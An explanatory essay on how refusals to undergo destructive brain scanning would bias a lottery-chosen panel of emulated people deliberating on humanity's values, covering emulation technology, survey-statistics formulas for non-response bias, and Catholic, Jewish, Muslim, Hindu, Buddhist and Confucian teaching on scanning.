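# Refusing a brain scan: non-response bias in choosing emulated people to deliberate for humanity

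## What an invitation to become an emulated deliberator would ask

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Some people who write about humanity's long-term future have suggested that emulated people, running much faster than biological ones, could work through the hardest questions about values before humanity does anything it can't undo. An emulated deliberator is an emulation of a real person that takes part in this work.

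Choosing whom to emulate by lottery would give everyone the same chance of an invitation, but not the same chance of ending up on the panel, because people can decline. The invitation touches on their beliefs about the body, the soul, death and personal identity. If people with certain worldviews (connected beliefs about what exists, what a person is and what matters) decline more often, those worldviews will be less common among the deliberators than in humanity as a whole. Survey researchers call this kind of gap non-response bias. Its size depends first of all on what the invitation would ask people to do, which depends mostly on how scanning works.

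### How to make a brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. Researchers first record activity in a living brain to learn when its neurons (signalling cells) fire and how they respond to input. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and EEG, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp, are harmless, but neither can isolate the activity of a single neuron. To do that, researchers have to insert electrodes into the brain, or genetically alter neurons to glow when active and watch them through a microscope.

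The next step is to make a wiring diagram, or connectome, which maps the neurons and the synapses where they connect. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, remove it and cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They photograph every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes.

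The last step is to build the model, which represents each neuron as a set of equations. These contain adjustable numbers for properties such as the strength of a synapse or the time the neuron takes to recover after firing. Researchers set these numbers using the recordings and the wiring diagram. They can then check the model against recordings that weren't used to build it, or connect it to a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

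The mapping step matters most to anyone holding an invitation. It uses destructive scanning, which records a brain's structure by preserving and slicing it, and ends the biological life of a living subject. Zanichelli and colleagues call mapping inherently destructive and describe it as work on the dead. Resolving a synapse requires detail on the scale of tens of nanometres, throughout the brain. Living tissue scatters light, so a two-photon microscope, one of the better tools for imaging a live brain, reaches only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse's brain. A human brain is more than ten centimetres long. Dead tissue can stay under a microscope for as long as the work takes. Expansion microscopy, a newer technique, swells the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can make out synapses. It may turn out much cheaper, but it also destroys the brain.

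A chatbot trained on someone's letters would not require a scan, but it would be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues use a very similar example to distinguish the two. A language model trained on a diary may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would reproduce the internal causes of the behaviour, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters greatly for deliberation about values, which is meant to find out what people would conclude about arguments they haven't yet met.

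### From fly to mouse to human

The most complete result so far is a map of the wiring in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues published in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), who worked on the map at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* that it is the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, and that mapping a human brain is not yet possible.

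| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Largest map at the level of synapses | whole brain and nerve cord | 1 cubic millimetre | about 1 cubic millimetre |
| Share of the brain in that map | all of it | about 0.2% | about 0.00008% |
| Most ambitious model | whole brain, a few behaviours | single regions | all neurons, much simplified, with guessed wiring |

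A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Even the mouse sample is still under study. Science Media Centre Spain's *Published a detailed map of the connections between brain cells in mice* (2025) gives it about 84,000 neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues give about 120,000. Both put the connections at a little over 520 million. In the human sample, researchers have identified some 16,000 cells and fully proofread 104. Current mouse projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, 2 to 3% of a mouse's brain. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the American programme behind much of this work aims to eventually produce a wiring diagram of the entire human brain, but at a lower resolution than the mouse's.

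A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to reproduce the animal. In March 2026, a virtual fly from the company Eon Systems drew a good deal of attention. A model of about 140,000 neurons steers its simulated body, which walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that engineers chose by hand how brain signals translate into movement, that separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs, and that learning, hormones and changes in the wiring are largely missing. A fly that can't learn would be a poor model for an emulated deliberator, because deliberators have to be able to change their minds.

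The closest thing to a human-scale emulation is a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China, described in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the project lead of the brain emulation report. The researchers simulated all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, which took roughly ten hours. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The hardware would need to be more than a hundred times faster just to match a living person's speed, and the proposals call for emulations that run much faster than a person.

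Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. Better AI speeds up some steps (one recent tracing tool cuts human proofreading about eightyfold), but Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole process, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be preserved, cut and imaged. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also said in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away. Its estimate is not very independent, because it draws on the same report, which one of the institute's investigators co-wrote.

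Those dates are for a generic human brain. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many people, so Schons expects that the first emulations will not preserve anyone's personality. An emulated deliberator would require copying a particular person, including their memories, which Schons treats as a further and more speculative step. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation research, helps run a campaign that is still offering a $100,000 grand prize for the first true demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from static brain data, such as a wiring diagram.

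### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did most to make the idea known. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) places this period after humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to a low level and before it commits to any particular future, for instance by settling other star systems or remaking human nature. The long reflection doesn't require brain emulation, since biological people could do it, though slowly.

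Emulation is appealing because it would make the reflection quick. If emulated people ran at a thousand times natural speed, they could argue for a thousand years while the rest of the world waited one year. With software, unlike with a human assembly, organisers could also pause a discussion, or run it again from the same starting point with the arguments in a different order, to see whether the conclusions hold.

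A related suggestion is to use emulated people as a reference point for human values that an AI system's designers could consult when they don't know what people would want on reflection. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a version of this in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* in 2012. It defines a system's goal as whatever a precise model of a particular person's brain would eventually settle on, given an enormous amount of time to think in an idealised setting. Christiano offered this as a definition for the system to reason about, not as a plan to scan anyone.

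Others who raise the connection are just as tentative. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that some people hope AI built on the brain's architecture might be easier to align with human values, but their report doesn't cover ethical and social questions. Schons started out with that hope and is now less certain of it because AI is moving so fast. If the estimates above are roughly right, emulations will come too late to help with the AI systems of the next few years. The long reflection has no such deadline, so it's the more plausible use of the two. But it raises the question of whose brains to emulate, which Christiano's single idealised person does not.

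### From population to panel

Suppose the organisers borrow their method from citizens' assemblies, which seat ordinary people chosen by lot. They draw names from a list of some population, perhaps every adult alive. People missing from the list, such as those with no papers or fixed address and those in countries whose governments won't cooperate, are excluded without having refused anything. Some invitations never arrive, and some people will throw theirs away because they think a letter about uploading their brain is a fraud.

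People who read the invitation and believe it either accept or decline. Acceptance rates are already low in ordinary civic lotteries, which require little more than some weekends. Everyone who accepts joins the pool, from which the organisers draw a smaller panel to deliberate. They may use quotas, which are fixed ranges of seats for people with a given characteristic, such as an age group or a region. Someone who accepts but isn't drawn hasn't refused.

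In the simplest arrangement, the organisers would scan everyone who accepts the invitation and draw the panel from the finished emulations. The cost makes this unlikely soon. Schons estimates that, at today's equipment prices, mapping the wiring of each human brain after the first would cost tens of billions of dollars, so even a hundred people would cost more than a trillion. Organisers on any realistic budget would draw the panel first and scan only its members, which would also spare everyone else in the pool a needless destructive procedure.

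More people drop out after accepting but before being scanned, because they reconsider, fall ill, or are talked out of it by their families. Some scans will fail, and a failed destructive scan leaves no brain to scan again.

An emulation would remember agreeing to take part, but it might still want to quit, either on waking or after what feels like decades of deliberation. The invitation would therefore have to cover what happens after the scan, including whether the emulation can quit, how many copies the organisers may run, and who keeps the file. People will weigh those terms along with the scanning procedure itself.

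### Three offers

"Would you agree to a brain scan?" could mean at least three very different things.

In a living scan, a volunteer who is alive and possibly healthy undergoes destructive scanning. This helps the organisers because they know when the panel can start, can preserve the tissue in good condition, and can record the brain's activity beforehand, which gives them data on function and structure from the same person. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired data exceptionally rare even in animals. The volunteer might face surgery for the recordings and would then certainly die in the biological sense. People disagree deeply about whether the person would survive as the emulation.

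With a scan after natural death, the volunteer signs now and lives out an ordinary life, and a team preserves the brain when they die. This is a far smaller request, and it resembles leaving a brain to science, which people already agree to do. But brain tissue deteriorates quickly without a blood supply, so people who die suddenly or far from a preservation team would be lost. Relatives may also have a say. Unless the volunteer also accepted electrodes while alive, researchers would have to work out how the neurons behaved from their structure alone, which Zanichelli and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The only deliberators available on any given starting date would be people who had already died, most of them old, so young people would be nearly absent even if all of them had signed.

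The harmless scan, which is hypothetical, would record everything an emulation needs without hurting the volunteer. No known method comes close. A September 2026 press release about a new review of the field, the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, describes full synaptic mapping of a human brain by any means as far beyond what is technically or economically feasible.

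Harmless scanning today can produce a much looser likeness, called a digital twin. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Its scanners measure blood oxygen and flow at a resolution that is high for MRI but far too coarse to show a synapse. Under the distinction Zanichelli and colleagues draw, a model built on such data would be a simulation. The harmless scan is still worth discussing because it removes death and damage from the offer, which isolates any objection to becoming software at all.

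### Firm and conditional refusal

A conditional refuser would accept if the terms changed. One person might turn down a scan while alive because they object to dying early, but sign up for one after death. Another might want to be buried whole, but agree to a harmless scan. Changes unrelated to the scan might also be enough, such as a promise that the emulation can quit, or a spouse's blessing. A firm refuser, such as someone who believes nobody should turn a human mind into software, would decline on any terms.

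How strongly people refuse is a bad guide to whether they would accept better terms. Someone who is outraged by the invitation may accept if the scan is put off until after death, while someone who politely says "it's not for me" may refuse any offer. A single invitation can't distinguish them either, since it shows only how people respond to one set of terms. The organisers would have to make different offers to comparable groups and see how many more people accept as the terms get easier, or ask refusers what would change their minds, though the answers may be unreliable. Both are worth doing because the two kinds of refusal call for different remedies. Organisers can win back conditional refusers by redesigning the offer, though they may have to wait decades for volunteers to die. If a worldview leads its holders to refuse firmly, a better offer won't bring them into the pool, and their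 views will have to reach the panel in some way that doesn't require scanning them.

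## How refusal turns a random invitation into a biased sample

An invented population shows how much refusal can distort the pool. Everyone in it holds one of three worldviews. People with worldview A are comfortable with brain scanning, those with B are wary of it, and those with C object to it. The organisers invite 100,000 people to fill a panel of 100. A person's acceptance probability is the chance that they say yes if invited.

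| Worldview | Share of population | Acceptance probability | Acceptances | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4% | 2,000 | 86% |
| B | 30% | 1% | 300 | 13% |
| C | 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 1% |

A panel drawn at random from this pool would have about 86 members who hold A, 13 who hold B and one who holds C. The fifth of the population that holds C would have only one representative, even though the lottery was fair.

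### Two formulas for the bias

Statisticians usually write non-response bias in one of two ways, and Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives both. The simpler one divides people into accepters and refusers:

bias = refusal rate × (average among accepters − average among refusers)

The average can be of any numerical quantity. C's share is the average score when everyone who holds C scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. In the invented population, 97.7% of people refuse. C makes up 0.9% of accepters and 20.5% of refusers, so the bias is 0.977 × (0.9 − 20.5), or about −19 percentage points, which is the drop from 20% of the population to 1% of the pool. Bethlehem derives this formula for web surveys, which miss people without internet access, but the same arithmetic applies to people who could answer and refuse.

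The other formula gives each person a probability of accepting, which is more realistic, since the same person might say yes one week and no the next:

bias = covariance of acceptance probability and opinion ÷ mean acceptance probability

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product across people, minus the product of their averages. For C, the average product is 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002. Mean acceptance is 2.32%, so the product of the averages is 0.0232 × 0.2, or 0.00464. The covariance is therefore −0.00444, and dividing it by 0.0232 gives −19 points again.

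The covariance formula is more useful for thinking about causes. If acceptance is unrelated to opinion, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however many people refuse. The formula also shows that only relative acceptance (one group's acceptance rate divided by another's) affects the make-up of the pool. If all three groups became ten times as willing, accepting at 40%, 10% and 1%, the pool would be ten times as large but still 86% A, 13% B and 1% C.

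### Low response rates

A low response rate doesn't prove bias. If all three groups accepted at 0.1%, only 100 people in 100,000 would say yes, but they would be a fair sample. Raising the response rate can make bias worse. An advertising campaign that doubled acceptance among holders of A and had no effect on anyone else would nearly double the overall rate and cut C's share of the pool by almost half.

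The response rate is also a poor guide to bias in real surveys. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva collected 59 specialised studies in 2008 and found very little correlation between non-response rates and bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). The same review describes two American surveys, with response rates of 25% and 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons. But a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census did.

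A high response rate guarantees a limit on how much bias refusals can cause. Bethlehem gives a formula for the worst case. If 70% of people respond, and the population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, the result can't be wrong by more than about 33 percentage points. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 people completed, about 1.3% of adults, the formula gives a limit of more than 400 points, which is no help because a percentage can't be wrong by more than 100. The formula would probably give no useful limit for a brain scan invitation either.

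The same sample can also be more biased on some questions than on others. Suppose that 80% of people who hold A, 40% of those who hold B and 10% of those who hold C think people should be free to live as software. In the whole population, 54% think so. In the pool, 74% do, assuming that the accepters in each group are typical of it. On a question where the three groups agree, such as whether cities need more trees, the pool's answer would match the population's.

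Pew Research Center found that American phone polls with low response rates overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation by about 16 points, but showed little bias on party support or religious affiliation. The result for religion is only mildly reassuring here, because a person's religion might forbid a brain scan but wouldn't forbid answering a phone poll.

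### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A larger sample reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to bias. If the organisers sent ten million invitations instead of 100,000, they would only get a more precise measurement of a pool that is still 1% C.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup: a spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot, as long as somebody has stirred it. Meng shows that the error in any sample average is exactly the product of three numbers:

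error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much people differ. The correlation between holding the opinion and ending up in the sample is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. In a random sample with no refusals, ρ is extremely close to zero.

A weak correlation can ruin a sample. If the organisers invited everyone in the invented population, the correlation between holding C and accepting would be only about −0.07, which many researchers would dismiss as negligible, yet the pool would lose nearly everyone who holds C. Its estimate of C's share would be about as accurate as one from four people chosen at random who all replied, whether the pool had 2,320 people or 2.3 million.

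Meng's own example is the 2016 American presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. Meng calculated that with a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would predict Trump's vote share no better than answers from about 400 randomly chosen people.

Pollsters have tried to correct for this by matching their samples to the population on observable traits. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, tested this method in a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 election. The survey's organisers had started with a sample of adults based on census data and matched each one to the most similar person available in an online panel, using traits such as gender and race. The resulting sample still had too few Trump voters. The 4,035 respondents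 in California predicted Trump's share of the vote no better than 13 randomly chosen ones would have, and the 88 in Wyoming no better than 17.

Those figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they count respondents who didn't vote. When Chooi used only people with confirmed votes, about two-thirds of the correlation remained. People of the same age, sex and race can differ in politics, and their politics (or something that goes with it) affects whether they answer.

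Chooi also found that correcting the 2024 data with the average correlation from 2016 reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. Pollsters can make this correction because they can compare their earlier polls with election results. The organisers of the first emulated panel would have no earlier panel to learn from, and elections don't measure how many people believe that a scan would destroy the soul.

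A random invitation is still much better than a call for volunteers. In 2005, a Dutch literary prize let the public choose the winner on a website. More than 90,000 people took part, and 72% voted for a new translation of the Bible, which wasn't among the nominees, after a campaign by Bible societies and Christian media. Bethlehem uses the case to show how an organised group can take over an open poll. A group can't take over a lottery this way because nobody can invite themselves, but its members can still drop out of the sample by refusing their invitations.

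### Three kinds of missing data

Whether the organisers can repair the sample depends on why people are missing from it. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when analysts can safely ignore the reason. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data: missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and missing not at random (MNAR). Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains them. The names can mislead, since data that are "missing at random" can be missing for systematic reasons.

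Data are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of being missing. If a fire at a sorting office destroyed a random tenth of the invitations, the pool would be smaller but no less representative.

Data are missing at random if the chance of refusal depends only on things the organisers know. Suppose people over 60 accept half as often as younger people, but within each age group accepters and refusers think alike. Because the organisers know everyone's age, they can remove the bias by counting each older person twice or reserving more seats for older people. The National Research Council describes a 2005 survey on adult education in which women responded more often than men, and weighting the answers by sex solved the problem.

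Data are missing not at random if the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even after the organisers have allowed for everything they know. Van Buuren calls this the most complex case and gives the example of people with weak opinions, who may respond less often to opinion polls.

When people refuse a brain scan because of a belief about the soul, the bias is especially hard to correct for, because that belief is also one the panel is supposed to represent. People often refuse ordinary surveys because they're busy or dislike calls from strangers, and any link between those reasons and their opinions is partly accidental. Knowing a refuser's age, income and region won't help much here, because someone who matches on all three but accepted the scan probably doesn't share the belief.

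Meng points out that no one can detect non-response bias from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. If the pool is 1% C, the organisers can't tell from the pool whether C is rare in the population or is common but its holders mostly refuse.

If the organisers knew what everyone on the invitation list believed about the soul, they could adjust for it in the same way as age, provided that some people with each belief accepted. But population registers don't record these beliefs, and asking people about them may not get reliable answers. Bethlehem warns that people asked about their attitudes may never have thought about the subject, so they make up their minds on the spot and may answer differently another day. That seems likely for questions about whether a soul could survive in software.

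*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It uses signs of reluctance among people who did respond, such as an interviewer's rating of how cooperative they were, to estimate what non-respondents would have said. If reluctant respondents answer differently from eager ones, the method assumes the trend continues among those who refused. That might work for some conditional refusers, who may resemble people who only just said yes. It's much less convincing for firm refusers, because the answers of someone who hesitated over the time commitment tell you little about the views of someone who thinks the whole project is a sin.

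### When acceptance is zero

As long as some people who hold C accept, the organisers can at least restore C's share. In a survey, they would weight each C respondent by about 23 (C's 20% of the population divided by its 0.86% of the pool) and each A respondent by about 0.6. On a panel, they would set a quota of 20 of the 100 seats for C.

About 100,000 invitations would fill those seats on average, since 20,000 would go to people who hold C and one in a thousand of them would accept. But the organisers would have almost an even chance of falling short, so they would need to send about 140,000 to be 95% sure of finding 20. Even that many invitations would cost little compared with scanning a single brain.

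If nobody in C accepts, the organisers could invite every adult on Earth without filling any of C's 20 seats. Weighting doesn't help either, because the pool has no members of C to weight. The lottery algorithms that some citizens' assemblies use to correct for unequal acceptance can only choose among people who have accepted. Yet the pool would look almost the same as before, with 87% A and 13% B instead of 86% A, 13% B and 1% C. The organisers could fix the earlier shortage by sending more invitations, but they can't fix this one that way, even though C's share of the pool has changed by less than one percentage point.

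Chen, Li and Wu (2024), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, call the requirement that everyone has some chance of taking part the positivity assumption. A survey can appear to break this assumption either by chance or because a fixed characteristic excludes some people. A survey that recruits people at shopping centres misses everyone who stayed at home that week, but the usual corrections still work if all the consumers it wants to study had a reasonable chance of visiting. An online survey misses everyone who has never used a computer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that no rigorous correction is possible for this kind of exclusion with the data researchers normally have. Researchers would need to collect answers from some of the excluded people, or assume that those people resemble the ones they can reach.

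Someone who missed the invitation because they had just moved house was out of reach by chance. A firm refuser, like the person without a computer, has no chance of taking part, but the obstacle is a conviction. A conditional refuser is in between, because they may have no chance of accepting a scan while alive but some chance of accepting one after natural death. The terms of the offer may therefore determine whether a worldview is shut out completely.

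It's hard to tell an acceptance rate of zero from a very small one. If 20,000 people who hold C received invitations and none accepted, the organisers could be reasonably confident only that the true rate was below about 0.015%. At that rate, filling 20 seats would take about 670,000 invitations. The organisers would need a very long run of refusals before they had good reason to stop inviting people. Zhang (2018), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, makes the similar but more general point that the assumptions behind such corrections can be impossible to check using only the data that needs correcting.

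### Labels and the people who hold them

So far we have assumed that the organisers know who holds C. In reality they can't observe worldviews, so they would have to reserve seats for people with labels such as "Muslim" or "Catholic". People who share either label disagree about a great deal, including how much their religion should govern what happens to their bodies.

Suppose C is one of these religions. As before, one in ten of its members thinks people should be free to live as software. Suppose also that 1% of this group accept the invitation and none of the other members do. The religion's overall acceptance rate is still 0.1%, and 100,000 invitations still bring in 20 members. The quota is filled, and the panel appears to match the population perfectly.

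But all 20 members from C come from the tenth whose view most of their fellow believers reject. On whether people should be free to live as software, the panel would contain 40 supporters from A, 12 from B and 20 from C, or 72 out of 100, compared with 54% of the population. Without any quota, the pool would have been 75% in favour, so giving each group its correct share of seats removes only three points of a 21-point bias. If one in 10,000 of the other nine-tenths of C accepted, they would get about two of the 20 seats.

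The quota might still improve the panel. The 20 members know their religion's texts and arguments and could explain the majority's objections, perhaps very well. But they wouldn't hold those objections themselves, and an observer who checked the membership list would see nothing wrong.

There's good evidence that people select themselves in this way within groups, although it comes from a much milder request than a brain scan. In *How Social Processes Distort Measurement*, Abraham, Helms and Presser (2009) studied an American survey of how people use their time. They could compare respondents with refusers only because everyone in the sample had already answered another survey, which asked about volunteer work. Those who responded to the time-use survey had reported much more volunteering than those who didn't. The same gap appeared within demographic and other subgroups, so giving more weight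 to an under-represented subgroup would mostly have given more weight to its volunteers.

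## Religious and cultural objections to scanning a brain

Nobody has yet been invited to become an emulated deliberator, so no religious authority has had to rule on such an invitation. But priests, rabbis and jurists have spent centuries on related questions, such as whether someone may die for a good cause, whether doctors may dissect a corpse to learn from it, and how soon a family must bury its dead. A few have also written about uploading. Their answers give a fair idea of which offers would be unacceptable in each tradition.

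The table is a best guess at mainstream teaching, which individual believers may ignore. The last three rows are the least certain, because no central authority speaks for Hindus, Buddhists or Confucians.

| Tradition | Living scan | Scan after natural death | Harmless scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | ruled out | dissection is fine, the aim is suspect | no clear ban, same doubts about the aim |
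| Orthodox Jewish | ruled out | most authorities would refuse | burial law is no obstacle |
| Reform Jewish | ruled out | probably allowed | probably allowed |
| Muslim | ruled out | disputed | burial law is no obstacle |
| Hindu | mostly condemned | few obstacles if the rites go ahead | few obstacles |
| Buddhist | breaks the precept against killing | depends how soon it starts | few obstacles |
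| Confucian | disputed | injures a body owed to one's parents | few obstacles |

### A life held in trust

Volunteers for a living scan agree to a procedure that ends their biological life. Catholics have explicit reasons to refuse. The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic doctrine, states that consent can't justify an experiment that is wrong in itself, and that nobody may directly cause a person's death, even to delay the deaths of others. The American bishops' (USCCB) edition explains that God remains the master of life, and people are its "stewards, not owners".

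Catholics accept that a doctor may give a dying patient painkillers that hasten death as a side effect, provided that nobody intends the death as an end or a means. A defender of scanning living volunteers might argue that their deaths are also a side effect, since the organisers want only the recording. The comparison is weak because the painkiller would work just as well if the patient lived, whereas technicians make the recording by preserving and slicing the brain, which kills the volunteer.

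Jewish law lets people break almost any commandment to save a life, but murder is one of the few exceptions, and rabbis have traditionally treated suicide as closely related to murder. Muslims cite the Qur'an's command "do not kill yourselves", and Muslim scholars often describe the body as an *amana*, something God has lent people and will ask them about.

A believer can object to the scan without being certain that it kills. Moral theologians have long used the example of a hunter who shouldn't fire until he can tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a man. Anyone who thinks there's a fair chance that the scan kills will probably refuse on the same grounds, even if the organisers argue that the person goes on living as an emulation.

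Buddhists undertake not to kill, and under the monastic code, a monk who urges someone to die, or praises death to them, is expelled from the order if the person dies as a result. Monks could therefore hardly help invite people to be scanned alive if the scan would kill them. But in a well-loved story, the Buddha, in an earlier life, fed his own body to a starving tigress to save her cubs.

Confucians could argue for or against being scanned. The *Classic of Filial Piety*, a text more than 2,000 years old, begins by teaching that people receive their bodies, down to the hair and skin, from their parents and mustn't injure them. The same passage says the goal of filial piety is to live in a way that brings honour to one's parents. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, held that a good person would give up life before giving up what is right. A Confucian might therefore argue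 that dying to help humanity settle its values honours one's parents and puts what is right before life.

Hindus generally condemn suicide, but some accept *prayopavesa*, a fast to death for people near the end of their lives who have no duties left. That exception wouldn't cover a volunteer who dies in a brain scan to take on the demanding work of deliberating for humanity.

### Cutting and burying the dead

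Waiting until the volunteer dies naturally avoids killing them, but much of the problem remains for Orthodox Jews. The living have a duty to bury a corpse quickly and whole, and not to disfigure it or make use of it.

The leading case comes from eighteenth-century London, where a patient had died after surgery for a bladder stone and doctors wanted to open the body to learn how to treat future patients. According to the law journal article *Cadaver Donations* (2021), a rabbi named Fishels reasoned that an autopsy that might save others would meet a need of the world. Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague, agreed in principle, but only if there were people "right here, before us" whose lives the autopsy might save, and there were none in London.

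Moses Sofer, writing a generation later, considered a case much closer to the organisers' offer, in which a living man wants to sell himself to doctors so that they can dissect him after his death and learn medicine. Sefaria's *End-of-Life in Halakha #7*, a collection of texts on Jewish law, includes his ruling that such a man "does not enter the class of saving a life at all". Jacob Ettlinger, a nineteenth-century German rabbi, was stricter than either of them about autopsies in general, but Sefaria's *Collected Responsa in Wartime, Autopsy* records that he made an exception for a person who had agreed beforehand. Sofer and Ettlinger therefore seem to disagree about whether people can waive the respect that others will owe their bodies, which is the question that matters most to a volunteer.

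Tzohar, an Israeli Orthodox organisation, still uses the rule about patients "before us" in *Donation of Postmortem Brain Biopsies for Dementia Research*, its published answer to someone whom researchers had asked for brain tissue. It explains that most authorities permit an autopsy that gives immediate information about a disease someone has now, but almost all forbid giving one's body to pure research, even if the research may eventually help patients. If dementia research is too remote from current patients, a panel that debates the long-term future is far more remote.

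Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious academy, has published a discussion that questions whether the benefit of training doctors is as unlikely as Landau assumed. Someone who believed that the panel would reduce the risk of human extinction could try a similar argument for brain scanning, but rabbis would have to accept a much longer chain of events, most of it guesswork.

Reform rabbis take almost the opposite position to Tzohar on the brain. The Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR) encourages using the brain for long-range research and considers this as helpful as relieving suffering now. Conservative rabbis are somewhere in between. Their international association, the Rabbinical Assembly, describes donating one's body to research as a possible conflict between values in Jewish law, because burial is delayed and the body may not be returned whole.

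Burying the body whole would be a serious practical problem for the organisers. Cut into 30-nanometre sections, a human brain would make more than three million slices. Landau thought burying every part of a body was only a custom, and the CCAR agrees, but Moshe Feinstein, a leading Orthodox authority in twentieth-century America, held that every part must be buried. On Feinstein's view, the organisers would presumably have to keep all the slices and return them for burial.

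Delay to the burial is less of a problem. The Human Tissue Authority, Britain's tissue regulator, explains in *Brain donation* that donating a brain doesn't usually affect funeral plans, because most brain banks collect the tissue shortly after death. The family could bury the rest of the body on time.

When collection may start depends on what counts as death, which rabbis also dispute. The Forward's *May Brain-Dead Jews Donate Organs for Transplant?* quotes the view of the London Beth Din, a rabbinical court, that death comes when the heart and breathing stop. But Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council accepted a bill that equated brain death with the end of life, according to The Forward's *Israeli Rabbinate Okays Bill Equating Brain Death With End of Life*. The dispute is crucial for transplants but matters less here, because a brain that has died while a ventilator keeps the heart beating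 is no use for scanning. The organisers would want to begin within minutes of the last heartbeat, but a rabbi who follows the London court would want to be sure that the heart had stopped for good.

None of this applies to a harmless scan. My Jewish Learning's *Does Judaism Permit Autopsies?* recommends CT and MRI scans as increasingly practical alternatives to autopsy because they leave the body intact and don't delay the burial.

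Muslims also have a duty to bury the dead quickly, and they cite a saying of Muhammad that breaking a dead person's bone is like breaking it while they're alive. Medieval jurists argued about exceptions, such as whether someone could cut open a dead pregnant woman to save a child still moving inside her. Among the main schools of Sunni law, Shafi'i jurists generally allowed this and most Hanbali jurists did not. Modern councils have built on the permissive rulings. In 1987 the Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca allowed dissection to investigate crimes, identify diseases and teach medicine, on conditions that included burying all the parts afterwards.

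The Muslim argument most helpful to the organisers comes from Kasule, a physician and scholar, who compares leaving one's brain to a research bank with making a will (Kasule, 2014). Kasule reasons that if people can decide in advance what happens to their property and their funeral, they can also decide what happens to their brain, and that this right passes to a legal guardian when they can no longer exercise it. The argument would cover a scan after natural death fairly well, as long as the scan counts as research. It also gives the guardian a say, so a volunteer's acceptance might not be final.

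Catholics have much less trouble with dissection. The Holy See's catechism permits autopsies for scientific research, and cremation unless the choice expresses a denial that the body will rise again. A Catholic might likewise judge a scan after death by the person's intention, accepting it as a way to help research but not as an attempt to escape death. Protestants have no single teaching authority, and Utne Reader's *how and why donate your brain to science* describes most denominations as leaving decisions about the body to individual conscience.

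Even Catholic teaching, though, has not treated the brain quite like other organs. The Vatican's older *Charter for Health Care Workers*, which a new edition replaced in 2017, ruled out brain transplants on the grounds that the brain ensures personal identity. The rule still appears in East Tennessee Catholic's *What is Catholic Church teaching on organ donation?* (2022). It concerns transplants, not scans, but a strict reader could extend it to emulation, because an emulation, like a transplanted brain, is supposed to carry a person's identity into something other than their body.

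Hindus usually cremate their dead, and the *Bhagavad Gita* compares a soul changing bodies to a person changing worn-out clothes, so a missing brain shouldn't harm the soul. It might still upset a family, particularly where the chief mourner breaks the skull during the cremation to release the soul.

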